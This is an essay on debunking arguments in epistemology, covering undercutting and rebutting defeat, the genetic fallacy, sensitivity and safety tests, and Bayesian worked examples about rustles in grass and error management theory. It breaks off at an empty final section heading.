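# Does explaining where an intuition comes from dissolve the question it raises?

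## What debunking, answering and dissolving mean

A debunking argument lowers trust in a belief or intuition by explaining how it arose. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at beliefs about morality, God, free will, consciousness, colour, numbers and the passage of time. The explanation typically names a cause, such as natural selection or a quirk of perception, that has little to do with whether the belief is true. Most of the debate is about whether people who learn of that cause should give up the belief. Another issue is what happens to the question behind the belief. An explanation of why people believe in free will might show that they have none, leave the question as open as before, or remove the impression that there was anything to ask.

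### A haunted house

A family believes its house is haunted. They hear moaning on the stairs at night, and two of the children have heard footsteps overhead. Then a builder finds a gap in a window frame and shows that the draught through it makes the moaning. The children heard footsteps because they are frightened, and a frightened person lying awake in the dark will hear steps in the creaking of a floor.

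If all of this is correct, it could bear on the family's evidence (the noises and a strong sense that somebody was up there), the answer they believed (that a ghost is in the house), or the question they were asking (whether the house is haunted). A family that accepts the builder's account tends to stop trusting the noises, stop believing in the ghost and stop discussing whether the house is haunted, all at about the same time. But each of those steps needs its own argument. Even if a draught causes the noises, there could also be a silent ghost. Anyone who infers from the draught alone that there is no ghost commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin alone.

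Whether the builder has answered the family's question also depends on how they put it. By explaining that a draught from the window made the moaning, he has told them whether a ghost made it, but not whether there is a ghost in the house.

Researchers have looked for explanations of this kind in real buildings. For *An investigation into alleged ‘hauntings’*, Wiseman, Watt and colleagues (2003) sent visitors around two parts of Hampton Court Palace in England and asked them to mark on a floorplan where anything unusual happened to them. Of the 462 people who completed the questionnaires, 215 reported at least one experience, most often a change in temperature. Only 30 of those 215 thought a ghost was definitely or probably responsible. In this study and a second one, in the vaults of Edinburgh's South Bridge, people reported more experiences in the areas with a reputation for being haunted,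 and their prior knowledge of that reputation did not explain the difference. The locations of the experiences correlated with physical conditions, including lighting levels and the variance of the local magnetic field. Wiseman and colleagues conclude that ordinary surroundings could produce alleged hauntings "at least in part", a much weaker claim than the builder can make about the window.

The children's footsteps also have a rough counterpart in the laboratory. *I see moving people*, an experiment from January 2026, used displays of moving dots with visual noise added. Its results indicate that observers who expect to see a walking person are readier to detect one, though fear may work differently from expectation. In *Infrasound exposure is linked to aversive responding*, Scatterty, VonStein and colleagues (2026) played music to 36 people with or without sound too low for most people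 to hear, and linked the low sound to a more negative appraisal and a higher level of the stress hormone cortisol. Rodney Schmaltz, a co-author, told the radio programme Science Friday that a person who feels uneasy in a dark basement may be responding to an old boiler. A debunking explanation like this is a claim about causes and needs evidence, and his group was then still measuring whether supposedly haunted buildings contain more of this sound than others do.

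### Intuitions, and arguments that debunk them

An intuition is a judgement that seems true to someone who has not reasoned it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives as examples the judgements that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong and that a square cannot have five sides. Philosophers often reserve the word for abstract judgements like these, but in its wider sense it also covers the children's conviction that someone is walking about upstairs.

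A person can have an intuition without believing it, which is a problem for the view, held by David Lewis and some other philosophers, that intuitions are simply opinions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in different directions, and one line still looks longer even to a person who has measured both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to paradoxes, where a claim can keep its appeal for someone who has worked out that it is false. So a debunking argument may fully change what a person believes without changing the intuition. For example, the father who sealed the window himself may still feel at night that somebody is on the stairs.

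Philosophers also call these arguments genealogical debunking arguments. *Genealogy of Belief* (Srinivasan 2015) defines them as arguments from a premise about the causal origins of beliefs to a negative conclusion about their epistemic standing, or how well grounded they are. The conclusion is not that the beliefs are false. *Debunking arguments* (Korman 2019) gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. The reader should stop believing the book, because nothing connects the beliefs to the planet.

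Korman divides the argument into two premises. The explanatory premise denies a certain connection between people's beliefs on some subject and the facts about that subject. According to the epistemic premise, beliefs without that connection have some defect, such as being unjustified. For the haunted house the argument would run as follows:

- No ghost plays any part in explaining why the family believes in a ghost.
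- If so, the family's belief is unjustified once they learn this.
- So the family's belief is unjustified once they learn this.

A debunker can support the explanatory premise either by giving a complete explanation of the belief that never mentions the disputed facts, as the builder does with his draught, or by arguing that facts of that kind could not cause a belief at all. Critics of the view that numbers are abstract objects take the second approach, since an abstract object has no causal influence on anybody's brain. Neither approach implies that the believers were foolish. The family may have been reasonable to suspect an intruder until the builder came, and on Korman's account, learning the explanation undermines their belief.

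Not every explanation of a belief debunks it. In *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, traces his belief that he is wearing socks back through his visual cortex, his retina and the light that reached it to the socks themselves, so the fact explains the belief. When a traveller in the desert mistakes a mirage for a lake, the chain of causes contains no lake. Yudkowsky says this belief is explained away, because the causes that make it seem true do not include its being true. Finding a physical cause may not be enough to meet this condition. A believer in ghosts could accept that magnetic fields produce the feelings people have at Hampton Court and add that the ghost disturbs the field. To explain the feelings away, a researcher has to trace the causes back far enough to find that the field has an ordinary source.

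### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can take away a person's justification for a belief. It can rebut the belief, by giving evidence that it is false, or undercut it, by removing the support that earlier evidence gave without giving evidence for the opposite. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) illustrates the difference with a news story. A reader sees a report on the website BuzzFeed that an official persuaded someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers then independently report that the official did no such thing, they rebut the claim. If the reader instead finds out that BuzzFeed relied on a single anonymous source with personal interests at stake, this undercuts the claim, because the story is now a poor reason to believe the claim, which may still be true.

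Pollock and Joseph Cruz defined undercutting more exactly. If someone believes Q on the basis of P, an undercutter is a reason to doubt that P would not be true unless Q were true. The family relied on a claim of this form, that there would be no moaning unless there were a ghost. The draught is a reason to doubt that claim, because it would cause moaning even in a house with no ghost. It is not a reason to think the house has no ghost, since a haunted house can also have a badly fitted window.

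Undercutting comes in degrees, and it affects only the evidence it concerns. McGrath notes that a person can lose only part of the support that a reason gave. And if the grandmother believes in the ghost because of an old diary entry, and has never heard anything at night, the builder has given her no reason to reconsider. A single discovery can also both undercut and rebut, so the two terms describe effects that a piece of information can have rather than mutually exclusive kinds of information.

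### Four results for a question

Undercutting and rebutting describe what happens to a belief. The question behind it can end up in any of four conditions.

The answer to the question may be no. A tenant hears scratching and believes there are rats in the loft. Her brother climbs up and finds a branch scraping against the tiles, then searches the whole loft with a torch and finds no nest or droppings. The branch explains her belief, but it takes the search to answer whether there are rats. If he had come down as soon as he saw the branch, she would have known only that the scratching was no sign of rats.

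Learning that a clock has stopped leaves open the question of what time it is. Suppose someone reads four o'clock from a clock and then learns that it stopped the night before. He has lost his reason for thinking it is four o'clock but has no new reason to think it isn't. He should suspend judgement, which means taking no side on the question while still treating it as a good question, and find another clock.

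Some questions still have a true answer after the reason for asking them is gone. Suppose two photographs seem to place a man in two towns on the same day, and his colleagues wonder whether he has a twin. They then learn that the date on one photograph is wrong. He may still have a twin, but his colleagues would never have asked without the photographs, so the question is no longer worth raising. The man with the stopped clock still has a reason to ask the time, because he wanted to know it before he looked at the clock.

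Finally, someone may dissolve the question by removing the confusion that produced it, so that nothing is left to answer. The standard example is whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. One person says yes, meaning that the air vibrates, and another says no, meaning that nobody has an experience of hearing. They agree about the air and the absence of listeners, so once they notice that they were using "sound" for two different things, they have nothing left to disagree about. Dissolving a question takes more than rejecting it. To reject a question is to treat it as having no true answer among those it allows, perhaps because it assumes something false, and a person can do that and remain as puzzled as before.

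The builder's report is compatible with any of these results, depending on what else people know. An uncle who already had good reason to think ghosts do not exist will say the house is not haunted, but he could have said so before the builder arrived. Someone with no settled view about ghosts should suspend judgement. If the noises were the only reason the subject ever came up, the ghost has become like the twin. If the family cannot say how a haunted house would differ from an ordinary one once every noise is explained, their question begins to resemble the one about the tree.

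### The thesis and its rival

This report tests the thesis that explaining an intuition dissolves the question it raises. Yudkowsky (2008) states it most fully in *Dissolving the Question*, an essay that begins with the question of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls in a forest where no one hears it. He complains that philosophers respond to a question by trying to answer it, defining its terms, or proving that it is meaningless. None of these responses explains why the question seemed to need an answer. He proposes to explain that instead, until not even the feeling of a question remains.

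Yudkowsky wants an explanation to show how the mind produces the confusion, in steps that are not themselves confusing. Establishing that people are confused, or suggesting why they might be, is not enough. For example, someone could speculate that our ancestors lost status when they conceded an argument, and that we therefore have an instinct to quarrel over words. This would give the confusion a purpose without explaining how it works. For the question about the falling tree, Yudkowsky pictures a simple neural network. Its outer units stand for everything a person could check, and a central unit serves as a shortcut for computation. Even when every outer unit has its value, the central one can still seem unsettled, and to the person this feels like an unanswered question. He offers the network as a metaphor and grants that the brain is surely far more complex.

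According to the rival view, explaining an intuition only removes one reason for an answer. Its main support comes from Korman, who points out that debunking arguments cannot establish by themselves that the beliefs they target are inaccurate or that there are no facts of the kind in dispute. There may be such facts beyond anyone's reach, and the beliefs may match them by chance. Debunking can still remove an obstacle to accepting a conclusion. If a strong intuition was all that kept people from accepting that there are no moral facts, for example, they may accept this once the intuition is debunked, but other arguments are still needed to support it.

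Each view has an easy case. A vision scientist could fully explain why the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, and whether they are equal would still be a good question, which anyone can settle with a ruler. In the tree example, a person who understands how the puzzle arises has nothing left to measure. The disagreement is over the hard cases in between, and it depends on whether the question is about anything the explanation doesn't already cover. Nobody has to claim that every explanation dissolves a question, and Yudkowsky's example of the socks shows that he doesn't.

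The issue arises for AI because people readily see goals in machines. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) connects how people see language models with agency detection, the human tendency to infer that something acts on purpose, often from slight cues, as when a rustle in the grass suggests a lion. One could easily conclude from this that asking about a model's goals is a confusion. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on which of the two views is right about such cases.

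## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Logic teachers have long warned students not to judge a belief by its origin. If that warning held without exception, every debunking argument would be a mistake, and explaining an intuition could not help anyone answer the question it raises.

### The genetic-fallacy objection

Whether a belief is true depends only on what the belief is about. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, illustrates this with the belief that a cat is on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight or from a blow to the head. He also imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Voters who infer from her motive that the position is wrong commit the genetic fallacy. They would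 also commit it if the position had hurt her campaign and they inferred from her courage that she was right.

The term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. By Klement's account, it first referred to the mistake of confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. He cites a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification, and most versions of the objection now rely on this distinction. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports Reichenbach's example of a physicist. How the physicist finds a theorem belongs to the context of discovery, which psychologists, sociologists and historians can study. When he presents the theorem to the public, he reconstructs his reasoning to show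 how the facts support it, and this belongs to the context of justification. The distinction may also have had a political purpose. Ward quotes Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted to rule out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science, since on Reichenbach's view the fact that a Jew had proposed a hypothesis could not affect whether it was justified.

Anyone who accepts the distinction can pose a dilemma for a debunker. If people have good evidence for a claim, its origin is irrelevant, because someone who has checked the physicist's derivation learns nothing more about whether it is correct from hearing that he thought of it in the bath. If they don't have good evidence, the claim was already unsupported, and explaining its origin doesn't weaken the case for it.

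### Beliefs that depend on their source

This argument leaves out the many beliefs people hold because they trust a source. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. A player who takes its advice cannot check the millions of positions behind a move. He trusts the move because he knows what kind of program produced it. The program is his evidence for the move, so learning that it was faulty weakens that evidence. Yudkowsky doubts that a degree of confidence can be rational unless a reliable process produced it.

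People can also reason from a belief's origin when they have forgotten what that origin was. In one of Klement's examples, someone feels sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics but can't remember where he heard it. He knows he rarely picks up such beliefs by guessing, so the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some other reliable way, and the belief is probably true. Klement sees nothing fallacious in this. But a person who argues this way also has to accept objections based on the belief's origin. If a friend points out that he got the idea from a comedy sketch, his argument fails.

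Klement thinks that philosophers often rely on arguments like this one, for example when they treat a widely shared moral intuition as a sign that people have grasped a moral truth. A critic who explains the intuition by the culture its holders grew up in answers that argument by offering a better explanation of why they have it. Intuitions are unusually exposed to this kind of debunking because people don't reach them by reasoning. A person who appeals to one may have little to offer except that the claim seems true to her, and the debunker explains why it seems true.

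Klement concedes that although a reliable origin can show that a belief is probably true, an unreliable origin does not show that it is probably false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false because of its origin, a debunker would need a process that is wrong more often than right, and such processes are rare. Klement's examples are a set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it, and a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. A belief's origin can also show that it is false when the belief is about where beliefs come from. For example, if someone believes that all beliefs come from perception, but that belief did not come from perception, then it is false.

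In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Maarten Boudry (2021) defends debunking more boldly. At a Ouija board, several people rest their hands on a cup, which moves from letter to letter and spells out messages that none of them meant to write. Psychologists explain this by the ideomotor response, tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. Boudry asks whether anyone would say that this explanation leaves ghosts as likely as before. He also describes a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and turns out to suffer from delusions of persecution. Anyone who learns of the illness will stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

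Both examples are persuasive, but they depend on more than the explanation. In the friend's case, the explanation only undercuts his testimony. Without that testimony, his claim is about as unlikely as it would be for anyone else, because the CIA taps very few people's phones. If he were a journalist whose colleagues had all found taps on their phones, his diagnosis would be a much weaker reason to dismiss the claim.

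Boudry concedes that debunking arguments are never deductively valid, and that the history of a belief doesn't matter to someone with solid independent evidence. For example, the tobacco industry argued against public smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass one, but there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful. Boudry is less careful when he writes that cognitive science can explain why belief in God seems compelling "despite its falsity", because he would need a separate argument to show that the belief is false.

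Yudkowsky similarly concedes that genetic reasoning is formally a fallacy, because the original cause of a belief is different from all the current evidence for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so well that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky also warns that people who have accepted an idea tend to find support for it everywhere, so the evidence they gather afterwards may be less independent than it looks. He advises people who come to distrust a source to doubt everything they got from it, without simply adopting the opposite view.

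Ward concedes more than the others. He allows that genealogical critiques may be fallacious in one or more senses, but maintains that they are still useful in inquiry. Whether a critique is fallacious depends partly on the standard applied. The argument about the friend and the CIA is not deductively valid, because its premises could be true and its conclusion false. But it may be a good inductive argument, which only has to make its conclusion probable. Ward also describes a compromise that some defenders of Reichenbach's distinction accept, which is that the cause of a belief can matter to its justification, but someone has to show independently that it does. For example, a clunking noise in a car both causes and justifies the driver's belief that the car needs servicing.

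### The standard form

The philosopher Guy Kahane divides a debunking argument into two premises, as Korman does, but his first premise names the process that produced the belief:

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning that it does not track the truth of such claims.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

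The philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied the causal premise for one of his own beliefs. He said that he accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction partly because he had gone to Oxford and not to Harvard. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The epistemic premise is harder to establish. Cohen's choice of university has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound, but he presumably heard arguments for it at Oxford, and they may have been good ones.

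Showing that someone might have believed something else is not enough to cast doubt on their belief. Egeland (2022) points out in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that a person raised by flat-earthers would probably think the earth is flat, and that this gives no one else a reason to doubt that it is round.

Some debunking arguments, which Korman calls conditional, aren't meant to show that anyone's belief is unjustified. For example, a critic of the view that numbers are abstract objects may argue that people who hold it have to admit that the facts about numbers play no part in explaining their beliefs about numbers, and that they should then either suspend those beliefs or give up the view. She is arguing against a theory about arithmetic, and can still be quite sure that two and two make four.

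Both versions require an account of what makes a belief's origin count against it. Egeland complains that "failing to track the truth" is too vague to provide one. Philosophers have proposed several tests that are more precise.

### Would the person have believed it anyway?

A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false, and insensitive if she would have held it anyway. The man with the stopped clock would have read four o'clock at any hour, so his belief is insensitive, which is the right result.

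In a passage from *You just believe that because* (2010) that Egeland quotes, Roger White shows that some well-supported beliefs also fail the test. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitness reports and matching DNA, and concludes that the defendant is guilty. The jurors must then also believe that he isn't an innocent man whom someone framed by planting all the evidence. But if he were, they would have seen the same evidence and reached the same verdict, so this belief is insensitive. If that made it unjustified, they could not justifiably convict him either, which White calls absurd.

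The test can also be too lenient. Some claims, such as those of mathematics, could not have been false. Korman explains that, on the standard analysis, "if it had been false, I would not have believed it" is automatically true for such claims. Suppose someone believes a difficult but true theorem only because a magic eight-ball answered yes. Her belief passes the test, although she should plainly stop relying on it when she remembers where she got it.

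### Could the person easily have been wrong?

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the way the person formed it. Debunkers who use this test argue that a small change in history would have led people to different beliefs by the same process. Charles Darwin wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A debunker can take this as a sign that moral beliefs are unsafe.

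In Egeland's counterexample, a girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them, but to her own surprise she tells the truth. The girl could easily have formed a false belief, but Egeland thinks her true belief is justified and may even be knowledge.

This shows that a justified belief can be unsafe, but not that it would stay justified if the person found out it was unsafe. A debunker is mainly interested in what happens when people find out. Suppose the girl hears years later about the plan to mention storks, but not that her mother changed her mind. She would then have a reason to check what she was told. Egeland's case is therefore a problem for anyone who says that justified beliefs must be safe, but less of a problem for someone who says only that discovering that a belief is unsafe can undermine it.

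Mathematics is also a problem for the test. Korman describes a defense of the belief that one and one make two. The claim is true in every possible situation, and people would have believed it in any situation at all close to the actual one, because it is so useful. So they could not easily have been wrong, even if numbers have no influence on anyone's brain.

Other debunkers appeal to luck, arguing that a belief is undermined if only a coincidence could have made it true. Korman replies with the example of a teacher who sees on next term's class list that all 30 students are called Sam. This is an enormous coincidence, but the list still justifies her in believing it. The example helps only people who have evidence comparable to the list. Someone who relies on her moral intuitions to confirm those same intuitions, after a debunker has cast doubt on them, seems to be arguing in a circle.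 Her defenders reply that everyone has to trust some faculty without independent proof that it is reliable, and that a debunker can't forbid her to use her intuitions without first showing that they are defective.

### Do the facts explain the belief?

A debunker can avoid this dispute by treating the missing explanation as a defect in itself. On this view, someone who thinks a fact plays no part in explaining her belief in it should give up the belief, without first asking whether it is sensitive, safe or lucky. Korman calls this a direct defence of the epistemic premise, and it gives the right result in the haunted house case.

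A future event can't cause a present belief, so the principle would require people to suspend judgement about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Past errors raise a similar problem. Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Caloric doesn't exist, so it can't explain his belief, but Egeland follows the philosopher Shaun Nichols in holding that Lavoisier could have been justified if he had good evidence.

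A debunker could loosen the principle so that a belief survives if some further fact explains both the belief and what it is about. The laws of nature explain both why the sun will rise and why people expect it to, so that belief would survive. But many beliefs that debunkers want to reject may then survive too. People evolved to think it good to feed children because food keeps children alive, and a defender of morality can say that feeding them is good for the same reason. Korman thinks the most important open question about debunking is whether anyone can state a principle that allows beliefs about the future and still directly supports the epistemic premise.

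Another worry is that the principle refutes itself. It is an abstract claim about what people ought to believe, so a debunker who thinks such claims can't explain anyone's beliefs must also think the principle can't explain her own belief in it. Korman answers that this stops her from using the principle but doesn't prove it false. Someone who thinks that people's attitudes create the facts about what they ought to believe could still use it.

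In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici also object that something irrelevant may explain a belief that the person can justify independently. For example, a man may believe smoking is harmful because he has always hated the smell of cigarettes, but he may also have read the medical evidence. They propose defining debunking in terms of probabilities instead of explanations.

### White's doubts and Egeland's reply

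White begins his paper with his ordinary belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for it. So the objection "you just believe that because ..." has no force until the objector shows that the cause was a poor reason. White doubts the general principles that debunkers use to show this. Korman cites him for the objection about the future and the charge of self-refutation, as well as for the case of the jury.

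Egeland largely accepts these criticisms, but denies that debunkers need a special principle and proposes a simpler argument. The first premise identifies all the reasons that actually led someone to a belief. The second premise is that those reasons were never good ones, or that other information defeats them, or that the person did not properly base the belief on them. If any of these is true, the belief is unjustified. The argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on how the person came to hold the belief. If Cohen had accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction only to fit in with his colleagues, he would have had no good reason for it. If he accepted it because of a strong argument from his tutor, he may have had a good reason, and a debunker would need to show what was wrong with that argument.

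In support of this view, Egeland points out that philosophers have used debunking arguments since Plato and have never agreed on a single condition that makes them work. That is modest evidence, since they may not have found it yet. His own argument is valid, but its second premise already says that the belief lacks something a justified belief needs, which is what the two sides usually disagree about. He lists the ways a causal story could show this, but offers no test for whether a particular story does. His account does explain why the debate has to go case by case, and why a vague story about evolution or upbringing shows so little.

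Egeland's conclusion concerns one person's belief and the grounds on which she holds it. She may have better grounds that she has never used, so to show that she has no justification for believing the claim at all, a debunker would have to examine every reason available to her. Even if the debunker succeeded, the claim could be true. The tests of sensitivity, safety and explanation have the same limit, since they also concern how a person's belief is connected to the facts. If Cohen had held his belief only because he wanted to fit in at Oxford, he should have stopped relying on it when he realised this. But the published arguments for and against the distinction would have been as good as before, and he would have had to read them to find out whether it was sound.

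## How much a discredited intuition leaves behind, in numbers

Explaining where an intuition came from usually weakens it as evidence without making it worthless. How much confidence should remain depends on how often the intuition occurs when the claim it supports is true and how often it occurs when the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, uses those two rates to calculate the remaining confidence.

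### A rustle in the grass

A man walking through long grass hears a rustle and has a strong feeling that an animal is there. A ranger has told him that about one rustle in five comes from an animal and the wind causes the rest. So before he takes his feeling into account, the probability of an animal is 20%, which statisticians call the prior.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because for every rustle with an animal behind it there are four without one. The rule is:

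odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the man gets his feeling for 90% of the rustles that come from animals and 5% of the rustles that come from empty grass. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 18 gives 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 rustles, 20 come from animals, and he gets the feeling for 18 of those. He also gets it for 4 of the 80 that come from empty grass, so 18 of his 22 feelings are correct.

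Now suppose he learns that he is much jumpier than he thought and gets the feeling for 60% of the rustles from empty grass. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability of an animal falls to about 27%. Most of the support has gone, but his feeling still makes an animal a little more likely. A biased detector can be informative as long as it goes off more often when the thing is there than when it isn't.

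If he gets the feeling for 90% of rustles of both kinds, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at his prior of 20%. This is complete undercutting. Someone who hears that the feeling is worthless and concludes that the grass is empty is wrong, because there is still a one in five chance of an animal. The feeling would lower the probability below 20% only if he got it more often for empty grass than for animals, as with Klement's teenager who believes the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

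Bourget and Mendelovici use this boundary to define debunking. On their account, a person's justification for a belief is debunked when she learns that the justification is no more likely to be true if the belief is true than if the belief is false. In one of their examples, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. A bad student would have got the same grade, so the likelihood ratio is 1. They add that justification probably comes in degrees, which would make the jumpy man's feeling partly debunked.

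Their definition also explains what is wrong with believing a difficult theorem because a magic eight-ball answered yes, which the sensitivity test could not do. Its probabilities are a person's own degrees of confidence, and someone who is unsure whether the theorem is true can see that the eight-ball would have been just as likely to answer yes to a false one.

But the definition doesn't supply the two percentages. For the rustle, someone can search the grass after each feeling and keep a tally. When nobody can check the facts without relying on the same intuition, people have to guess how often it misleads them, and a debunker and a defender are likely to guess differently.

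### Where the prior comes from

Two people who reject the same evidence may end up with different beliefs. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Miriam Schoenfield (2025) describes someone who sees a wall that looks red, then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance at telling whether such walls are red. This discovery should undo only the change in confidence that seeing the wall caused. If she was 80% confident that the wall was red before she saw it, she should go back to 80%, and if she was 40% confident, to 40%.

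So a debunking argument can leave a person confident of the claim it targets, which is reasonable if she has a good basis for her prior. The walker took his figure of 20% from a ranger, who might have got it from hidden cameras. If the walker had instead worked it out by counting the rustles that felt like animals, the discovery that he is jumpy would also cast doubt on the prior. He would then need another source for how often animals cause rustles, or have to admit that he doesn't know.

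### Evidence that doesn't share the fault

Suppose the walker ignores his feeling and points a heat-sensing camera at the grass. The camera gives a signal for 80% of animals and for 10% of empty patches, perhaps because of warm stones. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a signal raises the probability of an animal from 20% to about 67%. This is true however unreliable his feelings have proved, because the camera doesn't depend on them.

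If the jumpy man gets both the feeling and the signal, he can multiply the two ratios, 1.5 and 8, which brings the probability to 75%. But this works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. If he asks a friend who heard the same rustle and is startled by exactly the same sounds, her feeling adds no evidence to his own. The camera could have a similar problem if its picture were blurred and he had to interpret it while frightened.

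A person who relies on a chain of reasoning has to check the whole chain as well as each step. Bourget and Mendelovici describe Ariadne, who learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class, infers that Vera is a good student, and then infers that a certain university will admit her. Ariadne later learns that Fred is involved in admissions there and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is a good student, and being a good student may still help applicants in general, but the grade is no longer a reason to expect that Vera will get in.

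### Why a good detector can give many false alarms

The jumpy man's tendency to make mistakes could have helped his ancestors survive. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that the mind is predictably biased wherever one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other during evolution. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses a related argument to explain why anxiety, pain and coughing so often occur when there is no danger. These responses usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic, so even a well-designed system will give false alarms.

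Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, work out how much evidence an animal should need before it treats something as a snake. The animal should react once the likelihood ratio reaches a threshold, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the odds against a snake, based on how rare snakes are compared with sticks. The second is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly ignoring a stick, divided by how much worse a miss is than correctly reacting to a snake.

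In their example there are nine sticks for every snake, and moving away from a stick uses one unit of energy. When snakes are nearly harmless, the animal should react only to strong evidence of a snake. If it loses 10 units by failing to react to a snake, it should react even to evidence that is only 0.82 times as probable from a snake as from a stick. If it loses 50 units, it should react even to evidence that is over five times as probable from a stick as from a snake. Because snakes are also rare, the chance that it is looking at one is then only about 2%.

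The same reasoning applies to the rustle. A calmer man with equally good hearing might get the feeling for only 5% of the rustles from empty grass, but also for only 30% of those from animals. The table compares the two men over 100 rustles, assuming that missing an animal is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Quieter man | Jumpy man |
|---|---|---|
| Animals missed, out of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| False alarms, out of 80 | 4 | 48 |
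| Total mistakes | 18 | 50 |
| Total cost | 704 | 148 |
| Probability of an animal, given the feeling | 60% | 27% |

The jumpy man makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the quieter one, but they do him about a fifth as much harm. His feeling is also weaker evidence that an animal is there. A debunker may be right that natural selection built people to react to imaginary animals, but she can't conclude that the feeling is useless or carries no information. The jumpy man learns more than the quieter one when he feels nothing. He misses so few animals that the absence of the feeling lowers the probability of one to about 6%, compared with about 16% for the quieter man.

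Better information would help both of them. Nesse points out that the more clearly an animal can distinguish danger from background noise, the fewer false alarms it needs for the same safety. The man in the original example, who had 90% hits and 5% false alarms, must have had much better hearing than either of them.

Error management sometimes favours misses over false alarms. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate how committed men are to them, because trusting a man who later leaves was the more harmful mistake. They reported this effect in a study of 217 people and replicated it in a second study. A feeling that is biased towards not occurring is stronger evidence when it does occur, so a debunker can't assume that every evolved bias makes people believe too easily.

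Experiments can establish a bias without establishing why people have it. For instance, Haselton and Nettle cite experiments in which loudspeakers moved along cables. Listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. Early warning of an approaching predator was plausibly worth the errors, but the experiments didn't test this explanation. Even if it is correct, it gives only the direction of the bias. Finding the likelihood ratio still requires measuring how often listeners are wrong.

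Cautious behaviour also differs from biased belief. A man who thinks there is a 27% chance that an animal is there may sensibly walk away without believing that one is. Haselton and Nettle count him as adopting the belief, because they use that phrase for anyone who behaves or reasons as if the claim were true. McKay and Efferson separate behaviour from belief, and argue that error management theory's new claim is that people may avoid serious mistakes by holding beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule. If the bias affects only behaviour, a debunker has nothing to correct, because the man's belief already matches his evidence.

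### When a random origin makes a belief probably false

Klement held that an unreliable origin rarely shows that a belief is probably false. His magic eight-ball, for example, is right about half the time. In *Philosophy of Biology*, the philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example that seems to show the opposite. He imagines deciding how many people are present in his introductory philosophy class by drawing a slip from an urn that holds a hundred slips, each with a different number. He draws 78 and announces that exactly 78 people are in the room. Anyone who knows how he reached this belief can reasonably conclude that it is wrong.

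The two examples are consistent once the prior is included. An eight-ball has two possible answers, yes and no, whereas the urn holds a hundred numbers, at most one of which is correct. Sober was equally likely to draw 78 whatever the size of the class, so the slip has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the claim that exactly 78 people are present is as improbable as it was before the draw. If 78 students were enrolled and nobody ever missed a class, the belief he formed from the same slip would probably have been true.

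A belief with a random origin is therefore probably false when it is one specific answer among many and nothing else supports it. Sober contrasts himself with a colleague called Rebos, who carefully counts the people in her class and finds 104. Her belief depends on how many people are there, so its origin is a good reason to accept it.

The slip also doesn't affect whether there is a right answer. Some number of people are in Sober's classroom, and he can find out how many by counting. Sober makes this point against people who argue that, because evolution and upbringing produced our ethical beliefs, no ethical statement is true. If those causes were entirely independent of any ethical truths, he says, our current beliefs would probably be untrue, but it wouldn't follow that there are no ethical truths. Showing that the causes are independent would also require claims about the ethical facts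 as well as about the causes.

### Losing the reason to ask

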